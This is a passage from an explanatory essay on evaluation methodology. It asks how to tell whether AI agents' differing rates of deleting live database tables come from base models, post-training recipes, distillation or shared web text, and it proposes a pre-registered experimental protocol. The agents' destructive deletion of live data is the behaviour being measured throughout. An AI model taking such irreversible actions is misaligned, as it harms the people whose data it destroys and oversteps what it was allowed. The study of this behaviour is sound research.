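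Evaluators can avoid relying on disclosures by using models' outputs to measure the distance between them, as PhyloLM does. Of these remedies, only this one has much chance of detecting undisclosed distillation, since a student trained on B's answers will often write like B.

Models can produce similar outputs because they are similar in size, even if they have no common origin. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the main "ability" standard methods extract from leaderboard scores is often little more than model size. Two large models from unrelated developers could therefore appear to have a common origin. Kearns improved on those methods by including size in the analysis, but evaluators can do this only when they know the size, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Even with more elaborate corrections, *AI Cartography*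 (2026) found systematic errors in benchmark scores that were unrelated to the ability of interest.

The similarity measure may also include the behaviour under study. Suppose evaluators measure similarity by comparing the models' responses to 100 database clean-up tasks. Models that delete tables will resemble one another, and so will models that ask first. If the evaluators then adjust for similarity, they remove the difference they wanted to explain and conclude that nothing distinguishes D from A.

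Using unrelated prompts, such as unfinished news stories, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Post-training can change how a model continues a news story as well as how it treats a database, so an adjustment based on news stories can still remove part of a post-training recipe's effect. Linguists face the same difficulty when they choose a sample of languages by how much their features differ. Output similarity works reasonably well for deciding which models to count as related, but poorly for separating pretraining from post-training, because both affect the same outputs.

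### Adjusting for the base model

When many developers have fine-tuned the same open base model, researchers can hold the base constant by comparing those versions with one another. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) does this with results for more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. The paper treats the base model as a confounder, since a strong base can raise scores in both instruction following and mathematics even if neither skill affects the other.

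Their method rests on two assumptions. The first is that, among the fine-tuned versions of any one base model, a few underlying abilities influence one another linearly, though the strength of these influences may differ between base models. The second is that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of those abilities, with the same weights for every base model. The researchers look for patterns within each group of versions, then search for the one set of weights that fits all the groups.

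Jin and colleagues studied versions of four base models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They found that general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. To test part of this chain, they trained three of the base models on about 500 examples of instruction following, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. They suggest that some apparent gains in mathematics after post-training may be gains in following instructions.

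The first link was less secure. When the researchers added two smaller base models, the first ability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, though the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. So even with hundreds of models, some of the causal findings depended on which base models were included. The researchers also mention a possible selection effect, since people fine-tune Qwen models especially often, probably because training improves their scores so much.

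The adjustment fails for closed models. It requires comparing models that share a base, and A and D presumably don't. If the analysis gives each of them its own base-model term, that term accounts for the model's entire deletion rate and leaves nothing to attribute to the recipe. Even with several models per developer, evaluators who don't know the bases might treat two releases as the same base with different recipes when the developer had pretrained the second one from scratch.

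Distillation is a problem even among open models. If hundreds of people fine-tune Llama and Qwen on answers written by the same GPT model, the resulting versions of each base model will differ partly in how much of that text they were trained on. An evaluator could then mistake patterns copied from GPT for a general law of how abilities develop. Training all models equally on the test task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, corrects for unequal practice but not for distillation.

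### A worked protocol

None of these remedies can replace an experiment, but evaluators can combine them with one. A complete protocol for the database test might have the following parts, and evaluators would fix everything that belongs in a registration in advance.

1. **Crossed open models.** The teams choose three open base models from different organisations and confirm from the weights that nobody built one from another. They train each with three recipes. All three recipes teach the same command format. P adds nothing, Q rewards asking before a destructive command, and R rewards finishing quickly. People write the examples, so that the recipes don't carry another model's habits into every agent. The teams repeat each training run with a different random seed, which gives 18 agents.
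2. **Scenarios.** A group that isn't involved in the training writes 20 clean-up jobs, each with a control version in which live data is safe. Each of the 18 agents runs ten times on each version, for 7,200 runs.
3. **Closed models.** Three sites test one finished model from each of six developers in a plain harness, with and without a confirmation step. Five runs per combination make another 7,200.
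4. **A check on the sites.** Each site also tests the same open agent in the plain harness, without the confirmation step, which adds 600 runs. If its deletion rate differs between sites, something is wrong with the setup at one of them.

That makes 15,000 runs, which would cost about $28,000 at the roughly $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid. Training the models and paying people to read transcripts would cost extra.

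The analysis treats scenarios as random effects and the three bases and three recipes as fixed effects, because three bases or recipes are too few to represent a population. If a recipe's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, its standard error with 20 scenarios is about 4.5 points, so the teams might interpret only differences of at least 10 points.

For the closed models, they report the average rate assuming lineage standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 points. With six lineages, three sites and a site standard deviation of 6 points, these give standard errors of about 4, 5 and 9 points. They also repeat the calculation leaving out each lineage in turn, and again after merging models into one lineage if their answers to unrelated prompts are very similar.

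The teams also agree on what they will write for each possible result before they have one.

| Result | Wording agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Q lowers deletions by at least 10 points on all three bases, and by similar amounts | "Recipe Q reduced deletions on the three base models we tested." |
| Q's effect differs between bases by at least 10 points, and also clearly differs in log-odds | "The effect depends on the combination of base model and recipe. We report no average effect." |
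| Bases differ by at least 10 points under every recipe | "The base models themselves contributed to the differences between these agents." |
| D deletes less than A in the same harness at all three sites | "D deleted less than A in these scenarios. We can't tell which stage of training is responsible." |
| The gap between A and D nearly disappears when both have the confirmation step | "With a confirmation step, A and D behaved similarly. This doesn't explain why they differ without one." |
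| All six closed models delete far more in the hazard versions than in the controls | "All six models deleted live data. They may have learned this from common text, so we can't say whether agents trained on other text would." |
| Rates for the check agent differ between sites by more than 10 points | "We make no claims about the models until we find the cause." |
| A difference is below 10 points or its interval is too wide | "The test didn't settle this question." |

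The second row requires a difference on both scales so that the teams don't announce an interaction that exists only in percentage points.

If Q made all three open models safer, the crossed experiment shows that a recipe can have such an effect. This makes it more plausible that D is safer than A because D's developer used something like Q, but D's actual recipe is unknown and its base model wasn't in the cross. Readers will be strongly tempted to combine the first and fourth rows and draw that conclusion, so the teams could register a sentence for this as well, such as "D's behaviour is consistent with training like Q, which we did not test on D's base model."

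### What only developers can answer

Some disclosures would help while placing little burden on the developer. Outsiders could work out at least some of how models are related if each company said which of its releases share a base model and which other companies' models generated text for its training. OpenAI's reference to unnamed third-party models would be far more useful with the names. Companies could also say whether their training data contained a published test scenario or close variants of it. To measure shared text, an auditor could compare coded fingerprints of the documents in two companies' pretraining data and publish only the percentage that match. Exact fingerprints would miss lightly edited copies, so that figure would be a minimum.

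To explain the gap between A and D, though, the developers would have to run experiments. The most direct would be to put D's recipe on A's base model, which neither company is likely to allow. They could get most of the way there with a public base model, Z, and a public recipe, R. Each developer trains its own base with R, trains Z with its own recipe, and lets an outside team test the results. An invented outcome might be:

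| | A's developer | D's developer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own base, public recipe R | 38% | 33% | 5 |
| Public base Z, own recipe | 36% | 11% | 25 |
| Finished model | 40% | 10% | 30 |

The first row compares the base models and the second compares the recipes. The two differences add up to the gap between the finished models, so it is reasonable to attribute 5 points to the base models and 25 to the recipes, though interactions between them could also have cancelled out. If the first two rows had each shown a difference of 5 points, the other 20 would have come from how each company's base and recipe work together. Neither company would have to reveal its data or give the other its recipe.

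This exchange still wouldn't show whether A, B and C behave alike because of text they all learned from. To test that, a developer could pretrain two versions of a smaller model, one with the forum answers that recommend dropping "old" tables and one without, then give both the same post-training recipe. If the version without those answers deletes much less, common web text is a likely cause of the agreement. If it deletes just as often, those answers probably aren't the cause, but some other shared text still could be.
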